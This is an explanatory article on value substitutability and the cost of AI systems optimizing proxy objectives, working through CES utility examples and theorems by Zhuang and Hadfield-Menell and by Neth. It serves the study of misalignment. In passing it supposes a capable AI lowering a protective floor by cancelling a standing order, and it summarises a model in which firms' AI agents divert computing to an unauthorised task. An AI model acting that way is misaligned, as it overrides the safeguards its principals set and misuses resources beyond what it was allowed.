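# Are some human values non-substitutable, and does that make optimizing a proxy catastrophic?

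## What does it mean for one value to make up for another?

People value many things, such as health, friendship, freedom and beauty, and most choices give up some of one to get more of another. Substitutability is the degree to which such an exchange can leave things as good as they were. It matters for artificial intelligence because designers give AI systems objectives that cover only part of what people value, or that weigh the parts wrongly, and a capable system will sacrifice whatever its objective omits. The mistake does little harm if gains elsewhere make up for the sacrifice, but it might destroy nearly all value if nothing can.

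The usual illustration is King Midas. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus lets Midas choose a reward, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. He is delighted until he sits down to eat. The bread stiffens in his hand and the wine becomes liquid gold in his mouth. In Brookes More's 1922 translation, "Plenty could not lessen hunger". Bacchus takes pity and sends him to wash the gift away in a river, so this Midas survives. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a mathematical study of AI objectives, opens with a Midas who starves and describes his wish as an incomplete representation of what he wanted.

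In the *Politics*, Aristotle used the fable of Midas to argue against the idea that riches are simply a quantity of coin. He asked how something can be wealth if a man may have plenty of it "and yet perish with hunger". Coin normally replaces food because its owner can buy some, but it can't when nobody will trade or when all the food its owner touches turns to gold. If Midas had turned only one apple to gold and still had a full larder, he would have been better off than before. How well one thing replaces another can therefore depend on the circumstances and on how much of each is left.

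Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, applied the same worry to the whole future. His essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind that holds almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. He suggests that such a mind would replay one highly optimized experience until the end of time. He also describes a mind that has the feelings of discovery and love without discovering or loving anything, and another that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he does not know whether this last one is possible. He concludes that "a single blow and all value shatters", though he thinks only some blows would do this. In an earlier essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose loss, even one at a time, would destroy most of the future's expected value. The general claim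 that strong optimization for slightly wrong values leads to futures of little worth is now called value fragility. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, credit Yudkowsky with this use of the word "fragile".

Suppose people care equally about ten things. If the worth of a future is the average of the ten, losing one completely lowers it by a tenth, but if the worth is their product, losing one lowers it to zero. Yudkowsky's example assumes something close to the product, at least for boredom. It also assumes that the mind doing the optimizing would remove all variety and not leave some by accident. These premises are separate, so someone could accept either one and reject the other.

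### Attributes and exchange rates

An attribute is a quantity that makes a state of the world better or worse. True utility is a function that scores how good each state is, counting all attributes. A proxy is the simplified or inexact function that someone optimizes in its place. A subset proxy depends on only some of the attributes, as Midas's wish did. A tradeoff proxy rises with every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rates, as when an employer who values quality twice as much as speed rewards the two equally. The feasible set contains the states that resources and physics allow, and an attribute's floor is the lowest level to which an optimizer can drive it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, more of any attribute is always better and always uses more of a limited budget, so an optimizer must eventually take from one attribute to add to another. In *Against Proxy Optimization*,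 the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) points out that such models assume there is a correct way to trade attributes off, but he sets that problem aside.

Suppose someone has 100 units of food and 100 units of music. If she loses a little food, some amount of extra music might leave her exactly as well off as before. The combinations that are exactly as good for her as the original form an indifference curve. The slope of the curve at any point is the marginal rate of substitution, which here is the amount of music that makes up for losing one small unit of food. For most pairs of goods, this rate changes along the curve. She might skip one meal for a concert, but after several skipped meals she would want a lot of music to skip another, if she would accept music at all.

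The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of music to food, along an indifference curve, that goes with a one per cent change in the marginal rate of substitution. When σ is high, the goods replace each other easily, because the ratio can change a lot with little change in the marginal rate of substitution. When σ is low, even a small change in the ratio makes the scarcer good much more valuable relative to the other.

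Economists usually put σ into a utility function by means of the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, in which σ is the same at every point. For two attributes x and y that matter equally, it is

U = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The marginal rate of substitution is (y/x)^(1/σ). If our music lover has four times as much music as food, she will give up 2 units of music for one more small unit of food when σ is 2, but 4 units when σ is 1 and 16 when σ is ½.

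The formula is a kind of average. When σ is infinite, U is the ordinary average of x and y, so the two are perfect substitutes and the exchange rate never changes. At σ = 1 the exponent ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches √(xy), the Cobb–Douglas function. At σ = 0, U is the smaller of x and y. The two are then useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and a surplus of one adds nothing. In every case, equal amounts of x and y give a utility equal to that amount, so U = 60 means "as good as having 60 of each".

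The table gives the music she needs in order to stay as well off as she was with 100 of each.

| σ | U | Food falls to 80 | Food falls to 50 | Food falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | (x + y)/2 | 120 | 150 | 200 |
| 2 | ((√x + √y)/2)² | 122 | 167 | 400 |
| 1 | √(xy) | 125 | 200 | no amount |
| ½ | 2xy/(x + y) | 133 | no amount | no amount |
| 0 | smaller of x and y | no amount | no amount | no amount |

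For the small loss, the rows from σ = ∞ down to σ = ½ are not far apart, so someone who saw only small exchanges would have some trouble telling σ = 2 from σ = ½. But when half the food is gone, enough of the other good can make up for the loss if σ = 2, while no amount can if σ = ½.

### Four meanings of "non-substitutable"

People who call a value non-substitutable can mean different things. They may mean that the attribute is essential, which is to say that utility is at its lowest without any of it, however much there is of everything else. In the CES function, both attributes are essential when σ is 1 or less, and neither is when σ is above 1. This definition only covers having none of the attribute. At σ = 1, our music lover could fall from 100 units of food to 1 and still be as well off as before, given 10,000 units of music. An essential attribute that is guaranteed to stay well above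 zero might cause little trouble.

Limited compensation is a stronger claim about the CES function: even unlimited gains elsewhere cannot make up for some losses, although some of the attribute remains. This happens whenever σ is below 1. At σ = ½, utility always stays below twice the amount of the scarcer attribute, so once food falls to 50, no quantity of music can restore the old level of 100. More music still helps, but by less and less. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling on utility is 512 times the scarcer attribute, and food would have to fall to about 0.2 units before music could no longer compensate. The threshold at σ = 1 is mathematically sharp, but it may matter little in practice unless one attribute becomes enormously more plentiful than the other, which economic growth could bring about. *Long-term substitutability between environmental and man-made goods* (Gerlagh and Van der Zwaan, 2002)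 shows that if growth continues, the continuous range of substitutability reduces to two cases, perfect and poor.

A threshold is a fixed level of an attribute below which nothing compensates. For example, a body needs a certain number of calories however good the music is. The ceiling that comes with a low σ also implies a minimum, but that minimum depends on the level of utility one hopes to keep. Someone with σ = ½ who wanted only to stay at a utility of 60 could let food fall to just above 30. *Subsistence and substitutability in consumer preferences* (Baumgärtner, Drupp and Quaas, 2013) adds a subsistence requirement to the CES function, so σ is no longer constant. In the journal version, *Subsistence, Substitutability and Sustainability in Consumption*, the requirement is for environmental services, and σ rises steadily with consumption above the requirement, approaching the ordinary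 CES value when consumption is very large. The same person, with the same preferences, can therefore treat two goods as good substitutes in times of plenty and as very poor ones near subsistence. An estimate of σ from well-supplied people could mislead about what happens when supplies run low.

One good is lexically superior to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. A low σ does not imply this. At σ = ½, the CES function above limits how much each good can make up for a shortage of the other, but it treats x and y alike, so neither is superior. The function U = x + y/(1 + y) does make x lexically superior. Here y always contributes less than 1, so one unit of x alone is better than any amount of y alone. Yet x is not essential, since having some y and no x is better than having neither. On a stricter version of lexical superiority, any amount of the superior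 good, however small, outweighs any amount of the other. This ranking has no indifference curves, so σ is undefined, and no continuous utility function can represent it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume continuity, so their model does not cover this stricter version.

All of these are claims about true utility alone. A loss can also go uncompensated because nobody can get enough of the other attribute. Neth describes a university department that maximizes its publication count and stops caring whether the papers are significant. Once significance is at its minimum, Neth says, no increase in volume can make up for it. But the formal condition behind the example concerns only feasible increases, so it could hold even if the department regarded significance and volume as perfect substitutes but its members could not write enough papers to make up for the loss.

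### Measuring the loss

Neth gives a numerical example of this kind that also shows two ways to measure loss. Total value is happiness x plus beauty y, so the two are perfect substitutes, but resources allow only states in which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and neither attribute can go below zero. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. An optimizer that pursues happiness alone ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Ideal loss is how far this result falls below the best feasible state, about 2.4. Actual loss is how far it falls below the starting state. From a start of 3 of each, actual loss is 1.75. From a start of 2 of each, it is −0.25, so optimizing the faulty objective made things slightly better.

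A result is suboptimal if its ideal loss is above zero, which is true of nearly everything people do. "Catastrophic" should imply at least a large actual loss, one that removes most of what made the starting state worth having.

Researchers have drawn that line in different places. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) places it between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or what the designer wants. It is meant to represent the designer's position before deploying any AI, which for an electricity grid would be the value of running it as people do now. The lower baseline is the best expected result from a very capable agent whose objective is unrelated to the designer's. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two, even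 though worse results may be possible.

Cross and colleagues call an objective η-catastrophic if optimizing it without limit is guaranteed to leave expected true value no higher than η, and catastrophic without qualification if η is the worst feasible value. This definition is flexible, but it stretches the word "catastrophic". If η is just below the best feasible value, an objective that leads to a nearly perfect world can count as η-catastrophic, and if the floors are high, even the worst feasible state may be tolerable.

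Both definitions require utility to do more than rank states. Economists often use a utility function only to record which states a person prefers. For that purpose, U, its square and its square root are interchangeable because they rank all states in the same order. They also have the same indifference curves, and therefore the same σ, but they give different sizes for the same loss. If proxy optimization takes U from 100 to 60, the loss is 40 per cent measured by U, 64 per cent by its square and about 23 per cent by its square root. So σ alone doesn't determine whether a loss is a catastrophe.

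A ranking is enough to tell whether the result is worse than the starting point and whether any gain could compensate for a given loss. Neth shows that a condition which guarantees a positive actual loss still holds under any relabelling of utility that keeps the order of states. Measuring the sizes of ideal and actual loss requires a cardinal scale, on which only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. On such a scale one loss can be twice as large as another, but "half of all value" has no meaning until someone chooses a zero. In one of their models, Cross and colleagues set the worst imaginable outcome at 0 and the best at 1.

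We can also translate utility back into attributes. A CES utility of 60 is as good as having 60 of each attribute, so a fall in utility from 100 to 60 is as bad as going from 100 of each attribute to 60 of each. This holds however we relabel the utility scale. The translation gives people a loss they can picture, though they may still disagree about whether losing 40 per cent of everything they care about would be a catastrophe.

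## How does substitutability set the cost of a wrong objective?

Suppose the music lover has 10 units of money to spend each week, and one unit of money buys one unit of either music or food. Let x now be her music and y her food, so x + y = 10, and let her true utility be the CES function with equal weights. Buying 5 units of each maximizes her utility, which is then 5. She then hands the shopping to an AI assistant whose objective counts only music, so it buys 10 units of music and no food.

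Her loss depends on σ. If σ is infinite, she loses nothing, because 10 of one good is as good as 5 of each. For any finite σ above 1, the state (10, 0) is worth 10 × 2^(−σ/(σ−1)), so she keeps (½)^(1/(σ−1)) of the best utility. That share is 50 per cent at σ = 2, 25 per cent at σ = 1.5, 6.25 per cent at σ = 1.25 and about a tenth of one per cent at σ = 1.1. If σ is 1 or less, she keeps none of it.

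So the loss does not jump suddenly at σ = 1. When σ is 1.1, food is not an essential attribute, but on a fixed budget the loss is already close to total. Showing that this assistant is harmless would therefore require showing that σ is well above 1.

These figures measure her loss relative to the ideal, but her actual loss depends on where she started. If she used to waste money and get only 3 of each good, then at σ = 2 the assistant takes her from 3 to 2.5. If she used to get only 2 of each, the assistant makes her slightly better off.

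### How low the neglected attribute can go

Now suppose she has a standing order for food that the assistant cannot cancel. The order sets a minimum for y, and the assistant spends the rest on music. The table shows her resulting utility as a percentage of the best utility.

| σ | Floor 0 | Floor 0.1 | Floor 1 | Floor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 96 |
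| 1.25 | 6 | 33 | 68 | 93 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 92 |
| ½ | 0 | 4 | 36 | 84 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 60 |

The floor matters as much as σ. At σ = 1, she loses everything if there is no floor, but she keeps 20 per cent with a floor of 1, which is a standing order for a fiftieth of the food she would have chosen. That is more than three times what she keeps with no floor at σ = 1.25, where the goods are fairly good substitutes.

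Neth makes the same point about the example in which an optimizer pursues happiness and neglects beauty, which cannot go below zero: "the lower bound rescues us". The resource limit in that example was 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so happiness stays below 4.33 however low beauty falls. If beauty could fall to −10, the optimizer would take it there to gain about 0.07 of happiness. Total value would drop from 4.25 to about −5.7, even though the two attributes are perfect substitutes.

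In the CES example, only the ratio of the floor to the budget matters, because doubling every quantity doubles utility. A floor of 1 with 100 to spend gives the same percentages as a floor of 0.1 with 10 to spend. A capable AI system may enlarge the budget, and it may also lower the floor by getting around whatever maintains it, for example by cancelling the standing order. Either change lowers the ratio and moves the result towards the left of the table, where σ makes the most difference.

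### One omission among many

Leaving out one of two attributes is a gross error. A careful designer might count nine things out of ten. Let there be n attributes with equal weights and a total budget of B, so that true utility is

U = ((x₁^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)/n)^(1/ρ).

The best state gives B/n to each attribute and is worth B/n. Now let the proxy count J of them. If the optimizer splits the budget evenly among those and the rest fall to zero, each counted attribute gets B/J, and true utility is (J/n)^(1/ρ) × B/J. Dividing by B/n leaves (J/n)^(1/ρ − 1). Since 1/ρ is σ/(σ − 1), the share that survives, for σ above 1, is

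(J/n)^(1/(σ−1)).

With nine of ten valued things counted, this is 90 per cent at σ = 2, about 66 per cent at σ = 1.25, about 35 per cent at σ = 1.1 and zero at σ = 1. With 99 of a hundred counted, it is 99 per cent at σ = 2 and 96 per cent at σ = 1.25, but still zero at σ = 1. So the loss from omitting one valued thing shrinks towards zero as their number grows for any fixed σ above 1, but at σ = 1 or below, omitting one loses all the value however many there are.

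The even split assumes a particular kind of proxy, such as a CES function with equal weights and a finite σ. If the proxy instead adds up the nine counted attributes, the optimizer gains nothing by spreading the budget, and the slightest difference in weights or costs would send all of it to one attribute. J is then effectively 1, and at σ = 2 only 10 per cent survives instead of 90.

The total loss at σ = 1 also requires the omitted attribute to fall to zero. Take ten attributes and a budget of 10, so that the best state has 1 of each, and suppose the omitted attribute cannot fall below 0.1. If it falls to that floor, the other nine get 1.1 each. At σ = 1, 87 per cent of the maximum utility survives, or 69 per cent if the floor is 0.01. At σ = ½, the figures are 55 and 9 per cent. So when there are many attributes, Cobb–Douglas utility (σ = 1) falls to zero if one is lost completely, but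 much of it can survive a near-complete loss. Much less survives when σ is lower.

The equal-weight Cobb–Douglas function ranks futures in the same order as a plain product of their scores, but one low score reduces it much less. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future could be, suggests that value might multiply across factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. It gives the example scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.021. The equal-weight Cobb–Douglas value is the sixth root of that product, or 0.53.

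Both numbers can be right because they measure value on different scales. Someone who takes the product as her cardinal scale would exchange this future for a 3 per cent chance of a perfect one, with a worthless future otherwise, while someone who takes the sixth root would want a chance of more than 53 per cent. They agree about every exchange of one factor for another but disagree about gambles. So people who call a flawed future nearly worthless because the product is small are assuming something about gambles as well as low substitutability.

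### When more of the rest cannot help

With a fixed budget, the assistant could only give her as much music as her food money would buy. A capable system might increase the attribute it counts by much more. How much music would bring her back to a utility of 5?

With no food at all, she needs 20 units of music if σ is 2 and 160 if σ is 1.25. If σ is 1, she needs 25 units of music when she has 1 unit of food and 250 when she has 0.1. The amount of music she needs rises quickly as her food decreases, but it is finite as long as she has some food.

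Below σ = 1 this stops being true, and we get what the first section called limited compensation. Hold food at its floor b and let x grow without bound. Since ρ is now negative, x^ρ shrinks to zero, and utility approaches (½b^ρ)^(1/ρ), which is

b × 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

Utility never passes this ceiling, which is 16b at σ = 0.8, 2b at σ = ½, about 1.26b at σ = ¼ and b itself at σ = 0. At σ = ½, someone with 3 units of food needs 15 units of music to reach a utility of 5, someone with 2.6 needs 65, and someone with 2.5 or less can't reach it with any amount of music. At σ = 0.8, she could lose four fifths of her food and recover with 77 units of music.

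Suppose the assistant is also good at making money and raises her weekly budget from 10 to 100, while the standing order stays at 1 unit of food. Before the assistant took over, she had 5 units of each good. Now she has 99 units of music and 1 of food. At σ = 2 this is worth 30, six times what she had. At σ = 1 it is worth 9.9, nearly twice what she had. At σ = ½ it is worth 1.98, less than half what she had, and it would stay below 2 however large her budget grew. The same objective can therefore leave her better or worse off, depending on σ.

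Yet her ideal loss is large in all three cases. The best use of 100 units of money is worth 50, and she gets 60, 20 and 4 per cent of that. At σ = 1 she has lost four fifths of what was possible but is still better off than she was. People who disagree about whether such a future is a catastrophe may be measuring from different baselines.

Production shows a similar pattern. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Jones notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, steps Jones calls "weak links". In the equal-weight CES function, if two inputs start equal and one grows 100-million-fold while the other stays constant, output grows 25-million-fold at σ = 2, 10,000-fold at σ = 1 and less than twofold at σ = ½.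 The comparison is loose, since real inputs don't have equal weights and output is not the same as value, but it shows that even enormous growth in one input can have little effect.

### A minimum requirement

Now give the music lover a subsistence requirement of the kind that Baumgärtner and colleagues add to the CES function. Let her require 2 units of food, and let σ be 2 apart from that. Above the requirement her utility is

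U = (½√x + ½√(y − 2))².

When she has 2 units of food or less, she cares only about getting more food, and any such state is worse for her than any state in which she has more than the required 2. With 10 units of money, her best choice is to buy 6 units of food and 4 of music, which has a value of 4.

The assistant's mistake now does much more harm. Without the requirement, a standing order for 1 unit of food left her with 80 per cent of the best utility at σ = 2. With the requirement, the same order leaves her worse off than she would be in any state that met her needs, however much music she has. An order for slightly more than 2 units leaves her with about 50 per cent, and an order for 3 leaves her with 83 per cent. Near the requirement, a small difference in the amount of food therefore determines whether her loss is moderate or disastrous.

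With these numbers, the general formula that Baumgärtner and colleagues derive for σ becomes

σ = 2 × [1 − (2/y) / (1 + √((y − 2)/x))].

Here is what happens to σ as the assistant moves money from food to music.

| Food | Music | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.03 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.73 |
| 2.1 | 7.9 | 0.29 |

σ reaches zero at the requirement itself. This decline happens only if the goods would replace each other easily when plentiful. Baumgärtner and colleagues find that if σ would be below 1 even in times of plenty, it returns to that same value close to the requirement. Drupp (2016), in *Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods*, uses the same kind of function to project a fall in σ from well above 1 to below it over three centuries of decline in nature's services.

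This would be hard to predict from her own purchases. When she chooses for herself, she always buys as much music as she has food beyond the requirement. Putting that into the formula gives σ = 2 − 2/y, which stays above 1 however poor she is, provided she can afford more than the required food. An observer who estimated σ from her choices would therefore conclude that food and music are substitutes. She reaches the combinations in the table where they aren't substitutes only when an optimizer with the wrong objective chooses for her.

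### Wrong weights and wrong form

So far, the assistant's objective has left out food entirely. If the designer gives the assistant a tradeoff proxy instead, does the kind of mistake in the proxy matter?

Suppose true utility is the equal-weight Cobb–Douglas function √(xy), where x is music and y is food, with 10 to spend and no floor. An assistant that instead maximizes the proxy x^0.6 y^0.4 buys 6 units of music and 4 of food, which gives a true utility of √24, or 98 per cent of the best possible. If the proxy's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, true utility is still 60 per cent of the best.

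Now let the proxy be 0.51x + 0.49y. Its weights are almost exactly right, but it treats the goods as perfect substitutes. Each unit of money moved from food to music raises the proxy by 0.02, from the first unit to the last. The assistant therefore moves all the money to music, which leaves no value at all.

We can see what goes wrong by letting the proxy be a CES function with weights a and 1 − a and its own elasticity, s. To maximize it on this budget, the assistant buys music and food in the ratio

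x/y = (a/(1 − a))^s.

The elasticity acts as an exponent on the error in the weights. When a is ½, the ratio is 1 for every finite s, so an error about substitutability alone does no harm. The results for a = 0.6 are below.

| Elasticity in the proxy (s) | Music | Food | Utility kept if the truth is √(xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 5.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 98% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 92% |
| 5 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 64% |
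| 10 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 26% |
| infinite | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The opposite mistake is to treat substitutes as complements. If true utility is 0.9x + 0.1y, the best state is all music, worth 9. An equal-weight Cobb–Douglas proxy makes the assistant buy 5 of each, worth 5, or 56 per cent of the best. Much of that loss comes from the wrong weights. With the correct weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a Cobb–Douglas proxy leads to 9 units of music and 1 of food, worth 8.2, or 91 per cent of the best. If the roles are reversed, so that true utility is Cobb–Douglas with those weights and the proxy is linear, the assistant buys no food and true utility is zero.

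In these cases, treating complements as substitutes is clearly the worse mistake. A linear proxy leads the assistant to a corner, where it gives up one good completely. A Cobb–Douglas proxy keeps it away from corners, which is wasteful only when the best allocation is at a corner. But when only one of ten attributes matters, an equal-weight Cobb–Douglas proxy spreads the budget over all ten and achieves a tenth of the best possible utility. And in the earlier case, a floor of 1 on food would have let the linear proxy achieve 60 per cent, slightly more than the 56 per cent achieved when treating substitutes as complements.

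AI designers choose between such forms. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for aligning assistants built on large language models, combines the user's welfare U and the model's welfare L, which might reflect efficiency or accuracy, as √(UL). Unlike a weighted sum, this objective doesn't let any gain in efficiency make up for leaving the user with zero welfare.

### What the example takes for granted

The budget is linear, so producing one more unit of food always means giving up one unit of music. Suppose instead that each good gets harder to produce as its quantity rises, and that the feasible states satisfy x² + y² ≤ 50. Small errors in the weights then cause very little loss. If true utility is √(xy), the best state is still (5, 5). Optimizing the proxy 0.51x + 0.49y, which kept none of the maximum true utility on the linear budget, now keeps more than 99.9 per cent of it, because the assistant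 stops where extra music would mean giving up too much food.

A curved feasible set does not protect against every wrong objective. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant run by an AI agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. The feasible set is curved, but the agent can still end up at the corner with the most meals and no satisfaction if its objective puts enough weight on meals.

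With a curved budget, leaving a value out of the objective lowers utility even when the values are perfect substitutes. In the same feasible set, if true utility is x + y, an assistant that counts only music reaches about 7.1 instead of 10. That is a loss of 29 per cent, compared with none under the linear budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a constraint of this kind for a content-recommendation system. Its true utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The proxy counts only the first two. If none of the four can go below zero, fully optimizing that proxy keeps 71 per cent of the best total. The 100 per cent in the top row of the floor table therefore depends on both the straight budget and the equal weights. If food were worth nine times as much as music, an assistant that bought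 only music would keep 11 per cent, even though the two were perfect substitutes.

The example also assumes full optimization. If she starts with 5 units each of food and music at σ = 1, and the assistant gradually moves money from food to music, she keeps 87 per cent of the best utility when half her food is gone, 60 per cent when four fifths is gone, and 20 per cent when 98 per cent is gone. Losing the last 0.1 units of food reduces her utility to zero. Most of the damage comes late, so a weak optimizer, or one that stops early, might do little harm with an objective that would be ruinous if a strong optimizer pursued it.

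The assistant also ignores how scarce food has become. At 9 units of music and 1 of food, one more small unit of food is worth 3 units of music to her if σ is 2, 9 if σ is 1 and 81 if σ is ½. If prices reflected this and the assistant's objective included them, low substitutability would counteract the neglect. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which this happens. Firms' AI agents divide computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, and they value both the firm's profit and a score from that task. Two sectors, say software and consumer devices, supply a final product with a Cobb–Douglas form. In Pinter's numerical example, adding AI capacity to the device sector makes software relatively scarce, so its price rises, the agents in software firms return to useful work, and total diversion falls. This effect disappears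 when the two goods replace each other easily enough. Complementarity therefore increases the harm from neglecting something, but it can also increase the reward for supplying it, which helps only if the objective gives profit some weight.

Finally, the CES function needs a meaningful zero. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (2024) uses the function to combine several goals into one and assigns minus infinity to any state with a negative amount of something. Food has an obvious zero, but beauty and freedom do not, and some things that matter, such as how pleasant or painful an experience is, seem to run below zero as well as above it. The choice of zero can determine whether losing an attribute counts as a total loss. If y is beauty instead of food, and the scale's zero is really one unit of beauty, then utility at σ = 1 is √(x(y + 1)) and the best state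 is worth 5.5. An assistant that spends all 10 units of money on music then leaves a utility of √10, or 57 per cent of the best, instead of the zero it leaves on the original scale. Anyone who claims that losing an attribute would be a total loss therefore has to say what having none of it would be like, and whether anything could bring that about.

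## What has been proved about optimizing an incomplete or inexact objective?

The music lover example used one family of utility functions and a few simple budgets, but some results hold much more widely. The best known come from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who model a designer, an AI agent and a world with L attributes.

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. A state is feasible if the cost function C gives it a value of zero or less and no attribute is below its floor. Both C and true utility U are continuous and increase with every attribute. The designer cannot write U down, so she gives the agent a subset proxy.

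The agent then changes the world gradually, along a path of feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume little about this path except that proxy utility eventually approaches its highest feasible level, or grows without limit if there is no highest level. The agent may take an indirect route and waste resources on the way. Their results about the end of the path therefore hold for any optimization method strong enough to raise proxy utility that far.

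### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

Their Theorem 1 is that if the path settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a system recommends videos using a proxy that counts clicks but omits the diversity of what people watch, and that it has settled at a state where diversity is above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly would free some resources, which the system could use to raise clicks by a small amount. The proxy score would then rise, because it includes the added clicks but not the lost diversity. The system therefore could not have finished optimizing while diversity was above its floor.

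This argument doesn't depend on true utility, so the omitted attribute falls to its floor whether people consider it irreplaceable or barely notice it, and however small the gain in clicks. Neth points out that true utility need not rise with the attributes in the proxy. A school might reward test scores only because scores and learning have gone together in the past. If learning takes time that pupils could spend practising for the test, fully optimizing scores still drives learning to its floor.

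The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about cost, which implies that giving up an omitted attribute always frees resources. That isn't always true. For example, a factory owner who cares only about output may look after the workers' health because sick workers produce less. The owner's objective omits health, but still protects it for as long as production depends on it. The model leaves out such cases, so the theorem is most relevant to an agent that no longer needs the omitted attribute to achieve its objective.

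The theorem also does not show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal", since the designer might have been willing to give up the omitted attribute. Showing harm requires some assumption about true utility.

### When every incomplete proxy is ruinous

Theorem 2 supplies such an assumption. For any utility level u, however low, optimizing any subset proxy eventually reduces true utility to u or lower if U and C satisfy a condition called compactness and an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

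The condition in Theorem 2 is that, for every u, the states within the resource limit that have utility of at least u form a compact set. A set is compact if it is closed, so that it includes its own boundary, and bounded, so that no attribute can go to infinity or minus infinity within it. The floors are not part of this condition. Roughly, the condition means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or push utility below u.

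Neth's example of happiness (x) and beauty (y) satisfies the condition. Its constraint, 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, keeps happiness below 4.33, so the total x + y falls without limit if beauty does. A floor for beauty below about −104.3 is enough to guarantee a total below −100.

The proof of this half of the theorem starts with the feasible states that have utility of at least u. By compactness, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can raise the proxy further by giving up a little more of an omitted attribute, if the floor allows it. The new state has a higher proxy score than every feasible state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. An agent that optimizes the proxy completely will score at least as high, so it will also end up in a state with utility below u.

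The other half of the theorem is that if the condition fails, this does not happen for at least one subset proxy. Neth gives an example with a linear constraint, x + y ≤ 5, and a true utility of x + 2y. An agent that counts only y gives up one unit of x for each extra unit of y. Since y adds twice as much utility as x, true utility keeps rising. The feasible state (−100, 105) has a utility of 110, and (−1000, 1005) has a utility of 1010, so the set of good feasible states is unbounded.

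But failing the compactness condition offers little protection. In the same world, an agent that counts only x gives up two units of utility for every one it gains, and it can do unlimited damage if the floor on y is low enough. Compactness is the condition for every incomplete proxy to be ruinous when floors are low, but some proxies may be ruinous without it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, which is roughly how much good one more unit of resources would do if spent on that attribute. They prove that a world meets the condition if (1) utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, (2) each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases, and tends to zero, and (3) the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive minimum.

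Sensitivity can fall because people care less about each further unit or because each further unit takes more resources. The theorem holds in either case, but only the first reason concerns what people value.

Their main example, the content-recommendation system described earlier, depends entirely on the second. The system has a limit on the sum of the squares of its four attributes. True utility is the plain sum of the attributes, so they are perfect substitutes as far as preferences go. The harm arises because the more of an attribute the system already has, the more of the others it must give up to add another point. If the proxy adds up only ad revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.07 of each and no content diversity or community well-being. Restoring one point of diversity would then lower revenue and engagement by only about 0.07 points combined, but the system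 has no reason to do it because the proxy leaves diversity out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate this system starting with high diversity and well-being, as a chronological or random ranking might produce. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value, whichever two attributes the proxy includes. Whether it ends below its starting value depends on where the attributes start. If revenue and engagement start at 3 and the other two at 5, true utility falls from 16 to 14.1. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 6, it rises slightly, from 14 to 14.1.

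The example does not fully fit the theorem it is meant to illustrate. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is above zero. Below zero, lowering it further uses resources instead of freeing them, so the system would leave diversity at zero even if its floor were −50. The sum of squares can therefore produce a disappointing result but not an unlimited loss. Neth's exponential cost function, which always rises with each attribute, can produce both.

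### Low floors and worst possible worlds

Neth's paper, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, makes two objections to Theorem 2. One is that the theorem has no consequences unless the floors are low. In his example, where beauty cannot go below zero, pursuing only happiness harms a world that starts at (3, 3) but slightly improves one that starts at (2, 2).

It helps to follow the path. Suppose the optimizer wastes nothing and reduces beauty only when it has to.

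| Happiness | Beauty | Total, starting from (3, 3) | Total, starting from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | – |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | – |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

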